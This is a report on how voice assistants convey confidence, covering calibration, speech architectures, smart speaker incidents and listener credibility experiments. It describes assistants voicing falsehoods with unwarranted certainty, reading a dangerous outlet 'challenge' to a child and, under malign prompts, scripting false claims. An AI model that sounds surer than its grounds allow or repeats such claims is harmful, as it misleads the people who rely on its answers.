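# Honesty and Expressed Uncertainty in Spoken AI Answers

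## How a spoken AI answer is made and what a listener cannot do with it

Voice assistants answer questions aloud on phones, smart speakers and telephone lines. Many now get their answers from a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting one word or word fragment at a time. These models are sometimes wrong, and they often word a wrong answer as firmly as a right one. A user reading the answer on a screen has several ways to notice an error, but most of them are lost in speech. Speech also adds signals of confidence, because people judge how sure a speaker is from the sound of a sentence as well as from its words.

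When someone asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, a text answer might open with "up to four days" and link those words to a food agency's page. It might add that "some food agencies give a much shorter limit, and it depends on how quickly you cooled the rice after cooking", then list a few storage steps. A voice assistant's whole reply may be "Cooked rice keeps for up to four days in the fridge." This repeats the agency's advice correctly, but without the link and the caveat, the listener cannot tell that the figure comes from one agency or that others disagree. The reply also leaves out the storage steps, which the listener would have had to remember if the assistant had read them out.

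### Three ways to build a voice

The oldest design is the cascaded voice system, a chain of three programs. Speech recognition turns the user's speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and text-to-speech software reads the reply aloud. ChatGPT's first voice mode worked this way, and OpenAI acknowledges in *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) that "information could be lost across models". Some is lost in speech recognition, which discards intonation, as *C3* (2025), a bilingual benchmark for voice models, points out. The language model therefore receives only the words.

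For honesty, the step that turns text into speech matters more than the step that turns speech into text. Before each word, a language model computes a probability for every word it might write next. It might write "four" after giving it 55% and "three" 40%, then write "four" on another question after giving it 99%. The text-to-speech program receives the same word both times, so it cannot distinguish the two cases. Any uncertainty the language model did not put into words is lost. The voice still needs a pitch and a pace, which come from the program's training, its settings and the text.

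The written answers that a cascade reads aloud often express little doubt. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson et al., 2025) describes a test from March 2025 in which the Columbia Journalism Review gave chatbots snippets of news articles and asked for the headline, date and publisher. ChatGPT answered wrongly 67% of the time, but it used phrases such as "it appears" in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer.

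One advantage of the cascade is that every sentence exists as text before anyone hears it, so a designer can check whether the caveat is still there. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* (2025), a test suite for voice systems, describes such pipelines as transparent and modular but prone to passing errors from one stage to the next.

A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio with no separate transcription step. In the turn-based kind, such as ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, a small program called a turn detector starts the model when a silence suggests that the user has finished. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) reports that this design preserved details that transcription had lost. In principle, the model's uncertainty could now affect the sound directly, for example as a pause before an uncertain figure, but nothing guarantees that it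 will. The model learns to talk like the speech in its training data, so if that speech is fluent and assured, its answers will probably sound that way too.

*A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which a stream of text still guides the reply, and the system produces the audio at the same time or just after. Alibaba's Qwen-Omni models go further by splitting the work between a Thinker, which writes the reply, and a Talker, which speaks it. The Talker used to receive the Thinker's internal representations of the text, which are the numbers the model computes while producing each word. The Qwen Team removed that connection in Qwen3-Omni, arguing in the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) that, for textual content, the words and their encodings carry effectively the same information.

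That seems fair for what the words mean, but not for how close the Thinker came to writing something else, which is what separates the 55% "four" from the 99% one. The change also let developers give the two parts separate instructions, one for the style of the answer and one for the style of the voice, so a hedged sentence in a brisk, assured voice became easy to produce. The Talker in the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) adapts its prosody (the pitch, speed, loudness and rhythm of speech) to the conversation, using the text and representations of sound and images. It can sound hesitant when the words are hesitant, but otherwise it has little basis for sounding hesitant. The Qwen Team kept the Thinker and Talker in *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026), released that September.

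A full-duplex model listens and speaks at the same time. It needs no turn detector because it chooses many times a second whether to talk, wait, interrupt or call a tool. OpenAI's GPT-Live, which powers ChatGPT's current voice mode, is a full-duplex model that also delegates hard questions to a stronger model in the background while it keeps the conversation going. The two models share the conversation's context but run separately, according to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article in the newsletter The Batch.

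Delegation reintroduces a text step between the question and the spoken answer. According to OpenAI's developers' guide to the feature, an application that runs its own background model sends the voice model plain text, at most 500 tokens (words or word fragments) per message, which the voice model then paraphrases. The stronger background model's answer can therefore be reworded twice, first into a short result and then into speech, and a caveat can be lost at either step. When OpenAI manages the background model, citations reach the application as separate data, which it may show on a screen if there is one. Listeners can also miss a caveat by interrupting. In OpenAI's template, the voice stops when the user cuts in, so a listener who says "thanks" after "four days" never hears a caveat that was due at the end.

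Developers can guard against some of this. The same guide includes a sample instruction for the background model to state when an outcome is unclear, and a few sample voice prompts in OpenAI's *Prompting GPT-Live* include instructions to keep every fact and qualification. But developers have to write these instructions, and the model may not follow them.

### Internal, expressed and perceived confidence

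Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. If a system gives 100 answers, each with 80% confidence, and 80 are right, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 60 are right, it is overconfident by 20 points. To score a system across all levels, researchers sort its answers into bins by confidence and measure the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers. The average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, is the expected calibration error. If the overconfident system also gives 300 answers at 50% confidence and 150 are right, the second bin has no gap, and the expected calibration error is (100 × 20 + 300 × 0) / 400, or 5 points, usually written 0.05.

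Low calibration error doesn't guarantee that a system's stated confidence will help listeners choose which answers to double-check. A system that is right 70% of the time and says "70%" after every answer is perfectly calibrated, but it gives its right and wrong answers the same confidence.

"Confidence" has three senses here. Internal confidence is how strongly the model's computations favour an answer. Expressed confidence is what the wording and voice convey, and perceived confidence is how sure the listener thinks the answer is. In the rice example, the model's computations may favour four days only slightly, but the spoken answer may express no doubt and leave the listener certain.

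Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared all of these in text. They put 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages to 23 versions of open models, and measured confidence in four ways:

- the probability the model gave to the option letter it chose
- how many of ten repeated runs agreed on the answer
- a percentage the model wrote
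- a hedging phrase the model wrote

Crowdworkers marked the lowest and highest confidence that each of 560 hedging phrases suggested to them. The option probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by repeated runs, hedging phrases and written percentages. The models' confidence estimates were less accurate when put into words.

Spoken answers, however, are usually sentences rather than option letters. When Terranova and colleagues removed the options for a smaller set of models, the hedging phrases did slightly better than the word probabilities, with an error of 0.490 compared with 0.537. In free text, the probabilities partly reflect how fluent a sentence is. Both errors are large, so a designer who wanted the tone of voice to reflect internal confidence would first need a more reliable measure of it. The models were also fairly small, at 1 to 32 billion parameters, so larger ones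 may do better.

Training can narrow the gap between internal and expressed confidence. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), the model Llama-3-8B at first expressed high confidence in its correct answers and in many of its wrong ones. After calibration training, it expressed low confidence in wrong answers where its internal confidence was low, and its answers got no worse.

People use and understand "possible" to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%, according to studies that Ulmer and colleagues review. Interpretations also differ between languages. Terranova and colleagues found that Italian and Hindi speakers perceived more confidence in the most doubtful phrases than speakers of the other five languages did. Speech adds intonation, pitch and hesitation, which *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) lists as cues that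 often signal confidence or doubt without words.

### What a caveat costs in seconds

Brysbaert's *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that people silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. Narrators read audiobooks at 140 to 180 words a minute, and estimates for other speech are similar, so 150 is a reasonable round figure for speech. At those rates, a 150-word answer takes 60 seconds to hear and about 38 to read. A 20-word caveat takes 8 seconds to hear and 5 to read.

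A caveat can make a short spoken reply much longer. The spoken rice answer has 11 words and lasts 4.4 seconds. Adding the 20-word caveat from the text version brings it to 12.4 seconds, nearly three times as long.

A reader can also skip a caveat, or return to it two paragraphs later when it starts to matter. Brysbaert notes that listeners have very little control over the speed of what they hear and cannot go back to a segment they misunderstood. They can ask for a repeat, but that takes another exchange, and they have to know they missed something.

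The voice could talk faster, but listeners may understand less. *A Lingering Question Addressed* (Kuperman, Kyröläinen and colleagues, 2021) tested the same people on reading and listening to matched texts. Comprehension of speech held up at 270 words a minute and fell steeply at 315. At 270, the caveat would take under four and a half seconds, slightly less than reading it at the average rate. But Brysbaert cites one study in which any increase in speed reduced comprehension of a formal lecture, and another that recommends 170 words a minute for dense radio news. Faster speech also doesn't help listeners go back to something they missed, and they would probably need to do so more often.

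A designer who wants a shorter reply has good reasons to cut the caveat first. The answer still makes sense without it, and every listener has to hear it, including those it does not concern. For products whose answers run long, OpenAI's guide suggests instructing the model to answer routine questions in "one or two short sentences". This does not rule out caveats, but it leaves room for one at most. The guide also lets the developer set the tone. Its sample prompt for a radio announcer includes the instruction "Sound confident and lively", with no exception for the sentences the model has least reason to be sure of.

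### What counts as an honest answer

In this report, an answer is honest if its wording and delivery convey about as much confidence as the system has grounds for. This definition applies to the answer, so it doesn't depend on whether software can intend to deceive.

Grounds have to come from something other than the model's internal confidence, such as the system's record on similar questions or the support that a source gives. Some researchers use a related standard, faithful calibration, which *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) defines as the alignment between a model's expressed and internal confidence. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0.5 means that the two are unrelated. A model that is internally 95% sure of a batch of answers, says "almost certainly" each time, and is right in 60% of cases meets this standard but still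 misleads people.

An answer can also mislead when every sentence in it is true. Ulmer and colleagues draw on the philosopher Paul Grice's account, in which conversation works because speakers try to be truthful, informative, relevant and clear. Admitting doubt is part of that cooperation, so a listener who hears no doubt will tend to assume there is none worth mentioning. The sentence about four days accurately reports one agency's advice, but it leaves people believing that the matter is settled.

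The standard is worded "about as much" because listeners interpret a word like "possible" in widely different ways, and a system should not be answerable for whatever any of them imagines. It is answerable for the impression ordinary listeners form, which researchers can measure. A system can also be honest without giving the whole 20-word caveat. "Up to four days, though some agencies say much less" has ten words and takes four seconds, slightly less than the flat version.

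## Smart speakers that read one search result aloud

Before language models wrote the answers, voice assistants mostly looked them up. Google Home, which Google launched in late 2016, took many of its answers from the company's search engine. Amazon's Alexa drew on databases, licensed publishers and the open web. Listeners often heard a sentence written for a web page, read in an assured voice, but could not see the page to judge whether that confidence was justified.

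### How one search result became the whole answer

In 2017, a Google results page normally listed ten web pages. For some searches, Google also copied a short passage from one of them into a box at the top, called a featured snippet. Google says on its help page that it shows snippets when it thinks a short piece of a website will answer the question, and it recommends them for people who talk to their devices. The selection is automatic, and Google described it in 2017 as an "algorithmic match to a given search query", so the software could choose a false passage if it fitted the question well.

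Small differences in a question's wording can change the answer. Search Engine Journal reports a test by Sarah Presch, a director at Dragon Metrics, who searched Google for a "link between coffee and hypertension" and got a snippet about caffeine raising blood pressure. When she added "no" to the front, she got a passage from the same Mayo Clinic article about caffeine having no long-term effects.

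Snippets look much like the boxes Google fills from its Knowledge Graph, a store of facts that it compiles from a range of reputable sites. Quartz gives the capital of France as a typical Knowledge Graph question. But a snippet comes from only one website. Strange questions are the riskiest, because few reputable sites have written about them and a conspiracy site may have the best-fitting passage.

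People who saw a snippet on a screen could still judge it. Benton Institute's *Google Has Picked an Answer for You* notes that the source appeared below the answer. Readers could open the page, see what kind of site it was, or scroll down to the other results. They could also use a link to report a bad snippet. Google Home read the passage aloud and stopped. Danny Sullivan, a journalist who covers search engines, wrote in Search Engine Land's *Google’s “One True Answer” problem* that Google's faith in its snippets seemed especially profound on the speaker. The answers sounded more certain, although Google had no better grounds for them than it had on the screen.

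Google Home kept one cue by opening each snippet with "According to" and the name of the source. Sullivan thought this was too weak and suggested opening with "Here's our best guess" or "We're not sure if this is correct."

Sullivan also explained why Google was unlikely to give snippets up. He had once asked Google Home, while standing at his open fridge, whether guinea pigs can eat grapes, and it answered immediately. Amazon, Apple and Microsoft restricted their assistants more tightly to databases and vetted sources, so those assistants made fewer embarrassing mistakes but could answer fewer questions. Google could not check every snippet by hand because it was showing about 750 million a day, based on Sullivan's figures of five billion daily searches with snippets on 15% of them.

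### Google Home and the alleged Obama coup

On Sunday 5 March 2017, the BBC's technology correspondent, Rory Cellan-Jones, asked a Google Home whether Barack Obama, who had left office six weeks earlier, was planning a coup. Donald Trump had accused Obama of wiretapping him that weekend, and the question was popular enough for Google's search box to suggest it. The speaker replied that Obama could be "in bed with the Communist Chinese" and may be plotting a communist takeover at the end of his presidency.

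The Independent traced the passage to a website called Secrets of the Fed, which credited the story to a video from the Western Center for Journalism. IBTimes UK traced it to an item that the right-wing site Western Journalism had published in February 2014. Google Home was therefore repeating a copy of a three-year-old prediction. It did not read out the next search result, an ABC News story headlined "No, former President Obama isn't planning a coup against President Trump".

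The ABC story suggests that snippets can go wrong even when reputable sites address the question, since Google had ranked a reputable page just below the snippet. Perhaps a passage asserting a coup matched the question more closely than a denial did, but Google did not explain the choice in its statement.

The answer contained two hedges, "could" and "may", but they came from the writer of the conspiracy theory and didn't indicate how reliable Google considered the page. They were also easy to lose, and John (2017), in *Google Home Served Up Conspiracy Theories About Barack Obama*, reported the reply without either word, as a statement that Obama was planning a coup. Google Home had no warning of its own to add because the selection process had found a passage that fitted the question without estimating whether it was true.

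Sullivan got a similar result that day when he asked whether Republicans were fascists. Google Home answered that Republicans equal Nazis, and credited a debating website. Quartz put both questions to Amazon's Echo, which replied that it did not understand. That was more honest, but the same restrictions would probably have left Sullivan's question about his guinea pig unanswered.

Google apologised and removed the snippet by hand, as it did whenever someone alerted it to a bad one. Sullivan pointed out in Search Engine Land that this depends on complaints from the people who ask, who may like the false answer. People who would object to hearing that Obama is planning a coup are unlikely to ask whether he is. According to TechYes, Google later trained its systems to recognise questions about things that never happened, such as "When did Snoopy assassinate Abraham Lincoln?", and said it had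 cut snippets for such questions by 40%.

### Alexa and the penny

In late December 2021, a ten-year-old American girl asked her family's Echo for a "challenge to do". She and her mother, Kristin Livdahl, had been copying physical challenges from a PE teacher on YouTube, such as rolling over with a shoe on one foot, and she wanted another. Taipei Times (2021) reports that Alexa's reply began "Here's something I found on the Web" and named the Our Community Now website. Alexa called the challenge "simple" and told her to push a phone charger halfway into a wall socket and touch a penny to the exposed metal.

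This can cause violent shocks and fires, and NBC DFW mentions reports of people losing fingers and hands. Livdahl, who was in the room, wrote afterwards that the incident had led to "another good conversation" about not trusting the internet or Alexa.

Our Community Now had published the passage as a warning. We Got This Covered gives the article's title as "Watch Out, Parents—the Viral ‘Outlet Challenge’ Has Kids Doing the Unthinkable!" and dates the craze to January 2020. Amazon did not explain how Alexa chose the article, but the wording suggests that Alexa matched the girl's request for a challenge to a sentence that described one. The sentence was meant to show parents what to stop their children doing, but it became an instruction when Alexa read it to a child who had asked for something to do.

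Alexa's answer included much of what Sullivan had wanted from Google Home. It named the source and began by indicating that Alexa had merely found the text somewhere. Neither cue helped, because the warning was in the title and the rest of the article, which Alexa left out. Anyone who opened the page would have seen "Watch Out, Parents" before reaching the part about the penny.

Amazon said it had taken "swift action" to fix the error, but did not immediately elaborate. Alexa was still taking passages out of context three years later. In October 2024, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact found that Alexa was reading out false claims from its fact checks without the verdicts. Full Fact puts two boxes at the top of almost every article, one with the claim and one with its conclusion. When asked whether the recent Northern Lights were natural, Alexa replied that a research facility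 in Alaska had generated them, and gave Full Fact as the source.

Full Fact also labels the claim and the verdict in the page's code, using a common web standard, so software can tell them apart. Full Fact's best guess was that Alexa had mistaken the claim for the answer. Naming the source did harm here because listeners heard a falsehood attributed to a fact checker.

Full Fact's *Amazon’s Alexa has been giving more incorrect answers attributed to fact checkers* (2024) describes further tests that found the same fault with articles by the Australian Associated Press and VERA Files, a fact checker in the Philippines. Amazon acknowledged that Alexa had pulled the answers "out of context" and fixed the ones Full Fact had reported. Days later, editors at VERA Files found that Alexa no longer repeated a false claim about Ferdinand Marcos's gold, but it said yes when they asked whether *The Simpsons*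 had predicted the mpox outbreak.

The Washington Post's *Amazon's Alexa has been claiming the 2020 election was stolen* (2023) had described the same pattern a year earlier. Alexa said that fraud had decided the 2020 US presidential election, and cited the video site Rumble. After the newspaper contacted Amazon, Alexa declined to answer the questions that reporters had flagged but still alleged fraud in reply to other wordings. When asked simply who had won, it correctly named Joe Biden and cited Reuters.

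### An audit of Alexa's news answers

Incidents like these make the news because they are striking, so they are a poor guide to how often voice assistants go wrong. Few researchers had measured that rate. *A Systematic Review of Ethical Concerns with Voice Assistants* (2022) found only three papers on misinformation. One of them reported that Google Assistant and Siri handled vaccine questions reasonably well, while Alexa understood fewer of them and was less likely to use authoritative sources.

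The most detailed study of news answers is by Dambanemuya and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Auditing the Information Quality of News-Related Queries on the Alexa Voice Assistant*. They first asked crowdworkers how they would put questions about trending topics to Alexa, collected 2,160 phrasings, and chose four common ones that suit almost any topic:

- "What happened to…?"
- "What is going on with…?"
- "Can you tell me about…?"
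- "What is new with…?"

For two weeks in October and November 2019, the researchers took Google's 20 top trending topics in the US each day and asked about each one in all four ways. A synthetic voice asked an Echo Plus the questions in a quiet room, with a minute between them, and Amazon's software transcribed the replies. Alexa responded to 1,024 of the 1,112 questions and correctly identified the topic in 777.

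The first author coded these 777 responses by looking up each topic online, and the two authors then discussed the codes until they agreed. They counted a response as relevant if it concerned the person or thing in the question, and judged accuracy only for relevant responses. Of the 777 responses, 556 (71.6%) were relevant, and all but three of those were accurate. Another 16.0% were irrelevant, and in the remaining 12.4% Alexa offered nothing useful.

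The 99.4% accuracy figure excludes irrelevant answers. If those count as failures, about 81% of the answers that offered any information were right. In one irrelevant answer, Alexa talked about Popeye the cartoon sailor when asked what had happened at Popeyes, where a man had been killed in a dispute over a chicken sandwich. Many listeners would catch that mistake but might miss outdated information about the right person, which appeared in 6% of the relevant answers.

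Dambanemuya and Diakopoulos also recorded each answer's provenance, meaning where the information came from:

| Source of the response | Share of the 777 understood questions |
|---|---|
| Unknown | 60.4% |
| Wikipedia | 18.6% |
| None (a stock reply that Alexa had no information) | 14.6% |
| All other sources, from Reuters to Amazon customers | 6.4% |

Excluding the stock replies, about 71% of the answers had no identifiable source. News organisations supplied only 1.4% of responses, all from Reuters or The Washington Post, although every question was about something in the news. The Google Home and penny answers were unusual in naming a website.

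The source also changed with the phrasing. "What is new with the impeachment?" brought up that week's testimony in the inquiry into Donald Trump, while "What is going on with the impeachment?" brought up a Wikipedia passage about demands for impeachment since George Washington's time. A person who asks only once cannot know that another phrasing would have worked better.

The audit covers one assistant over two weeks. More than half of its topics were people or sport, and most of the people were celebrities and athletes, so contested claims of the kind Google Home got wrong were probably rare. Alexa's responses were relevant less often for politics and other serious news (41%) than for lighter topics (57%). Both figures include questions Alexa misheard.

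### What regular users want to be told

Regular users of voice assistants say they want sources when they ask about serious subjects. *Voice-Based Assistants as Intermediaries for Sociopolitical Issues* (Greussing, Jonas and Taddicken, 2025) reports a survey of 803 regular users in Germany, conducted in August and September 2022. Just over half regularly used Alexa. Participants imagined an assistant answering questions about climate change, the coronavirus pandemic or politics, and rated the importance of various qualities from 1 to 7. Naming the sources averaged 5.3, and saying what is unknown or uncertain averaged 5.2. Conversation mattered less, at 4.4.

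Neutral interpretation and practical help also scored 5.3, so respondents gave nearly everything useful about the same rating. They did not have to choose between a caveat and a shorter answer, so designers cannot use the survey to determine how many seconds of caveat people would tolerate. It does show that respondents want more than a bare, unsourced answer.

Most of their questions were simple. The most common were about everyday matters such as weather and traffic, for which one answer without a source is usually enough. But the largest group of users, about a third of the sample, also frequently asked for help with decisions, such as weighing the pros and cons of electric cars. This group was the most inclined to see the assistant as a person. Across the whole sample, people who were more inclined to see it that way thought it more important to hear what is uncertain. Greussing and colleagues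 worry that seeing the assistant as a person might also make users less critical of what it tells them, but their survey did not test this. A later section covers more recent experiments on how listeners judge answers with and without a named source.

### NewsGuard's test of the newer assistants

Language models have largely replaced the snippet. ChatGPT Voice, Google's Gemini Live and Amazon's rebuilt assistant, Alexa+, compose their own answers, so they are less likely to read out half of a fact check word for word. They can still repeat a falsehood, and the listener may no longer even hear the name of a website. The Washington Post noted in 2023 that the old Alexa disclosed its sources, while most generative AI systems did not.

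NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published a test of all three assistants in February 2026. *Risky AI* (Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) used 20 false claims from NewsGuard's database, five each on health, US politics, global news and foreign disinformation. Each assistant received three prompts per claim, for a total of 60. The innocent prompt asked whether the claim was true, the leading prompt assumed it was true and asked for details, and the malign prompt asked for a script, such as a radio segment, that presented it as fact.

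Gemini Live repeated the false claim in 14 of 60 cases, ChatGPT Voice in 13, and Alexa+ in none. The report contradicts itself on the malign prompts. Its opening paragraph gives failure rates of 45% for ChatGPT and 50% for Gemini, and a later paragraph has them the other way round. The Decoder's *ChatGPT and Gemini voice bots are easy to trick into spreading falsehoods* describes NewsGuard's chart, which agrees with the later paragraph and gives rates for the other prompts too. Converted into counts, the chart's figures add up to the published totals:

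| Type of prompt | ChatGPT Voice | Gemini Live | Alexa+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leading | 2 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Malign | 10 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| All | 13 of 60 | 14 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

With the opening paragraph's version, the totals would be 12 and 15.

Most of the failures came from malign prompts. Someone who asks for a fake news bulletin already knows it is fake, so the people at risk are those who hear the recording later. The innocent prompts represent a listener who simply wants to know whether something is true, and ChatGPT and Gemini each failed on one of the 20 (5%). Leading questions fall between the two, because someone who has heard a rumour may sincerely ask why the rumoured event happened. On innocent and leading prompts combined, ChatGPT failed 3 times in 40 and Gemini 5 times.

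The test is too small to rank the systems for ordinary users. On innocent questions, Alexa+ differed from each of the other two by only one answer. Even if the 20 claims had been a random sample, one failure would be consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from below 1% to about 25%. NewsGuard instead chose falsehoods already in circulation, so the 5% failure rate doesn't show how often these assistants get everyday questions wrong.

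NewsGuard sorted responses into debunking the claim, failing to respond to it, and repeating it, but counted only the last as a failure. An assistant that replied "I can't help you with that" to everything would therefore get the same perfect score as one that debunked every claim, though the difference matters for honesty. According to Blachez and colleagues, Alexa+ often explained why a claim was false, but they did not report how many times it did so or measure how sure the voices sounded.

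Asked about the result, the Amazon vice-president Leila Rouhi cited "comprehensive guardrails" and said that Alexa+ draws on partnerships with news organisations including the Associated Press, Reuters and The New York Times, as well as more than 200 local newspapers. Licensed news would help an assistant recognise a false claim, and it is a real change from the earlier Alexa, which took election news from Rumble. It explains less about the results on malign prompts, where the assistant also has to refuse the user's request. NewsGuard credits access to accurate sources in its headline findings, but Blachez and colleagues acknowledge that the differences are hard to explain while all three companies keep much of their data and guardrails private. OpenAI declined to comment, and Google did not reply.

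The audit also has no text condition, so it cannot show whether speaking makes an assistant more or less likely to repeat a falsehood. NewsGuard tested 11 typed chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, at about the same time, and its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that they repeated false claims more than 28% of the time. But that test used a different set of ten claims, and the figure combines all 11 chatbots, so it is a poor baseline for the 22% and 23% that ChatGPT and Gemini scored aloud. A proper comparison would put the same claims to the same assistant in both speech and text.

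## Experiments in which people heard or read the same answer

NewsGuard tested what voice assistants say, but not whether people believe them. If hearing a claim makes people more likely to believe it, a false answer does more harm spoken than on a screen. Researchers have tested this by having people hear or read the same words and comparing their judgements. In most of these experiments, listeners judged the words slightly more favourably than readers did, and in two pairs of experiments they were also worse at telling false answers from true ones. Some small studies found little or no difference, and one set of experiments found that hearing the words made people more suspicious.

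### Two experiments with a made-up smart speaker

Gaiser and Utz (2024), in *Is Hearing Really Believing?*, ran the most direct test of spoken search answers. They conducted two preregistered online experiments, with 399 and 398 participants in Germany. They told participants to expect answers from either a new search engine or a new smart speaker, both called Yoursearch. One group read six answers laid out like search snippets, and the other heard Alexa's voice read the same words.

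The answers covered health risks (such as those of e-cigarettes), plain facts (such as the number of bones in the body) and practical advice. Half of them contained false information. For example, the advice on stopping a nosebleed was correct, but the advice on meeting a wolf was wrong and included feeding it. Each answer named, at random, a reputable source, a weak one or none. The reputable sources were official authorities and public broadcasters, and the weak ones included lifestyle magazines and question-and-answer sites.

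After each answer, participants rated how well the words "authentic", "believable" and "accurate" described it, from 1 (very badly) to 7 (very well). Gaiser and Utz averaged the three ratings into a credibility score. The average score was 5.66 among listeners and 5.44 among readers. The second experiment repeated the first with new participants, and the averages were 5.75 for listeners and 5.54 for readers.

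A gap of about a fifth of a point is small. The gap was 0.26 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. The standard deviation measures how widely people's ratings vary. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen listener would find the answers more credible than a randomly chosen reader would about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

Listeners in the first experiment also rated the device itself as more credible than readers rated the search engine (5.21 compared with 4.89). In the second experiment, this difference was smaller and not statistically significant.

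### How much a falsehood lowered the rating

Both groups rated false answers lower than true ones, but readers marked them down more. Gaiser and Utz fitted a statistical model to each experiment, which gives these estimates:

| Experiment | Form | True answers | False answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Read | 5.73 | 5.16 | 0.57 |
| First | Heard | 5.85 | 5.49 | 0.36 |
| Second | Read | 5.75 | 5.25 | 0.50 |
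| Second | Heard | 5.86 | 5.55 | 0.31 |

In the model for the first experiment, a true answer that people read scores 5.73, and a false one scores 0.57 points lower, at 5.16. Hearing an answer instead of reading it adds 0.12 points and reduces the penalty for falsehood by 0.21, so a false answer that people heard scores 5.49. The penalty for a heard falsehood is therefore 0.36 points, a little under two-thirds of the penalty in text. The second experiment gave almost the same ratio. The raw averages differ from these estimates by less than a tenth of a point.

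Most of the advantage of speech came from the false answers. Hearing a false answer rather than reading it raised its rating by 0.33 points, while hearing a true one raised it by only 0.12, which could be chance. An assistant that is often wrong would therefore gain more credibility from its voice than one that is always right.

Readers also tended to believe the false answers, rating them 5.16 out of 7, well above the midpoint of 4. Most of the misplaced belief was therefore present without any voice, and speech increased it slightly.

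Gaiser and Utz found that people who cared less about a topic distinguished more sharply between true and false answers. They had expected the opposite, because theories of persuasion predict that people who care about a topic think harder about what they are told. Gaiser and Utz suggest that the more involved participants may have skimmed because they thought they already knew the answer.

### How much a missing source lowered it

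In the first experiment, readers and listeners reacted differently when an answer named no source:

| Source named | Read | Heard |
|---|---|---|
| Reputable | 5.65 | 5.80 |
| Weak | 5.30 | 5.40 |
| None | 5.37 | 5.79 |

Readers treated an unsourced answer much like one from a weak source, but listeners treated it like one from a reputable source. Smart speaker answers are usually unsourced. In the audit of Alexa's news answers, most had no identifiable source.

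The second experiment confirmed only half of this. Listeners again gave unsourced answers at least as much credit as those with reputable sources (5.91 compared with 5.81), but this time readers gave them almost as much credit too (5.58 compared with 5.60). Gaiser and Utz therefore report no significant difference between the groups in how they reacted to the source (p = 0.17). That conclusion is hard to reconcile with their table for the same experiment, which shows a significant difference for unsourced answers (p = 0.006). It is fairly clear that listeners did not mind a missing source, but less clear that readers did.

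Listeners rated answers 0.4 points lower when they heard a weak source. In the first experiment, naming a reputable source did not make the smart speaker more credible, so a company that only wanted people to believe its assistant would do best to leave sources out. Gaiser and Utz recommend that smart speakers always name their sources and mention when other answers contradict the one they are about to give.

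### Whether the cause is the sound or the conversation

In the Yoursearch experiments, the group that heard the answers also believed they came from a smart speaker, which people talk to, while the other group believed it was using a search engine. In *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effect of hearing an answer from the effect of conversation by adding a chatbot that converses in writing. Utz was also on this team, so the work is not fully independent of the first study.

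In two preregistered experiments with 1,222 people in total, one group read answers on what looked like a Wikipedia page, another watched a recording of ChatGPT typing the same words, and a third watched a video of Alexa speaking them. Each answer had a true version and a false one, and the researchers swapped the versions between two sets of participants so that the results would not depend on some topics being easier to believe. In the first experiment, the false versions contained two to four errors, some of which people could catch by logic alone, such as advice to make loud noises near a wolf to avoid being noticed.

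In both experiments, people who heard Alexa were worse at telling true answers from false ones than people who read the encyclopedia page. In the first experiment, people who read the typed chatbot's answers did better than the listeners and about as well as the encyclopedia readers. In the second, they did worse than the encyclopedia readers and about as badly as the listeners.

Anderl and colleagues conclude that hearing an answer and getting it in a conversation both make people less critical. That fits the overall pattern, but the chatbot's results varied too much between the experiments to show how much each contributes. Half of the participants in the second experiment saw or heard unbranded versions and gave similar ratings, so brand names made no difference.

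Participants also rated how much they trusted each kind of source in general. They trusted online encyclopedias more than voice assistants or chatbots, but found the answers on the encyclopedia page the least credible. General wariness of Alexa evidently did not make people doubt the answers they had just heard from it.

*Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) tested the effect of adding a voice to on-screen text. In the experiment, 2,165 participants in the US, aged 18 to 90, each asked what looked like a language model 20 preset questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. Some only read the replies, while others also heard a synthetic voice speak them. The replies began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

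People who also heard the voice rated the replies as more accurate and the system as more human-like. The effect on accuracy ratings was stronger for health questions and weaker for careers and medication. The system's use of "I" had no general effect, but it made answers about medication seem more accurate and answers about careers seem less accurate, perhaps because "I" suggests expertise when the topic is medication and opinion when it is careers.

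The voice did not affect every possible sign of trust. Participants who heard the voice did not rate the system as more trustworthy overall, did not think a mistake would be less risky, and were just as likely to say they would check the answer elsewhere. The experiment did not compare true answers with false ones, so it cannot show whether adding a voice makes errors harder to spot.

### Risks and recommendations heard aloud

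Many serious questions have no single right answer, and a good reply sets out both advantages and risks. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and colleagues (2023), in *Language modality influences risk perception*, found that people can get a different impression from such a reply when they hear it than when they read it. In three experiments with 984 people, participants heard or read about the advantages and disadvantages of new technologies, such as vaccine strips and a charging mat. They then rated each technology's risks and benefits from 1 to 9.

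Listeners saw a wider gap between benefits and risks in all three experiments:

| Experiment | Benefit minus risk, heard | Benefit minus risk, read |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2.37 | 1.62 |
| Second | 2.03 | 1.50 |
| Third | 1.28 | 0.30 |

In the third experiment, readers rated the benefits only slightly above the risks (6.67 and 6.37), while listeners rated them well above (7.07 and 5.79). That experiment also included nuclear energy, pesticides and genetically modified food, which participants already knew about. For these topics, listeners and readers gave almost identical ratings.

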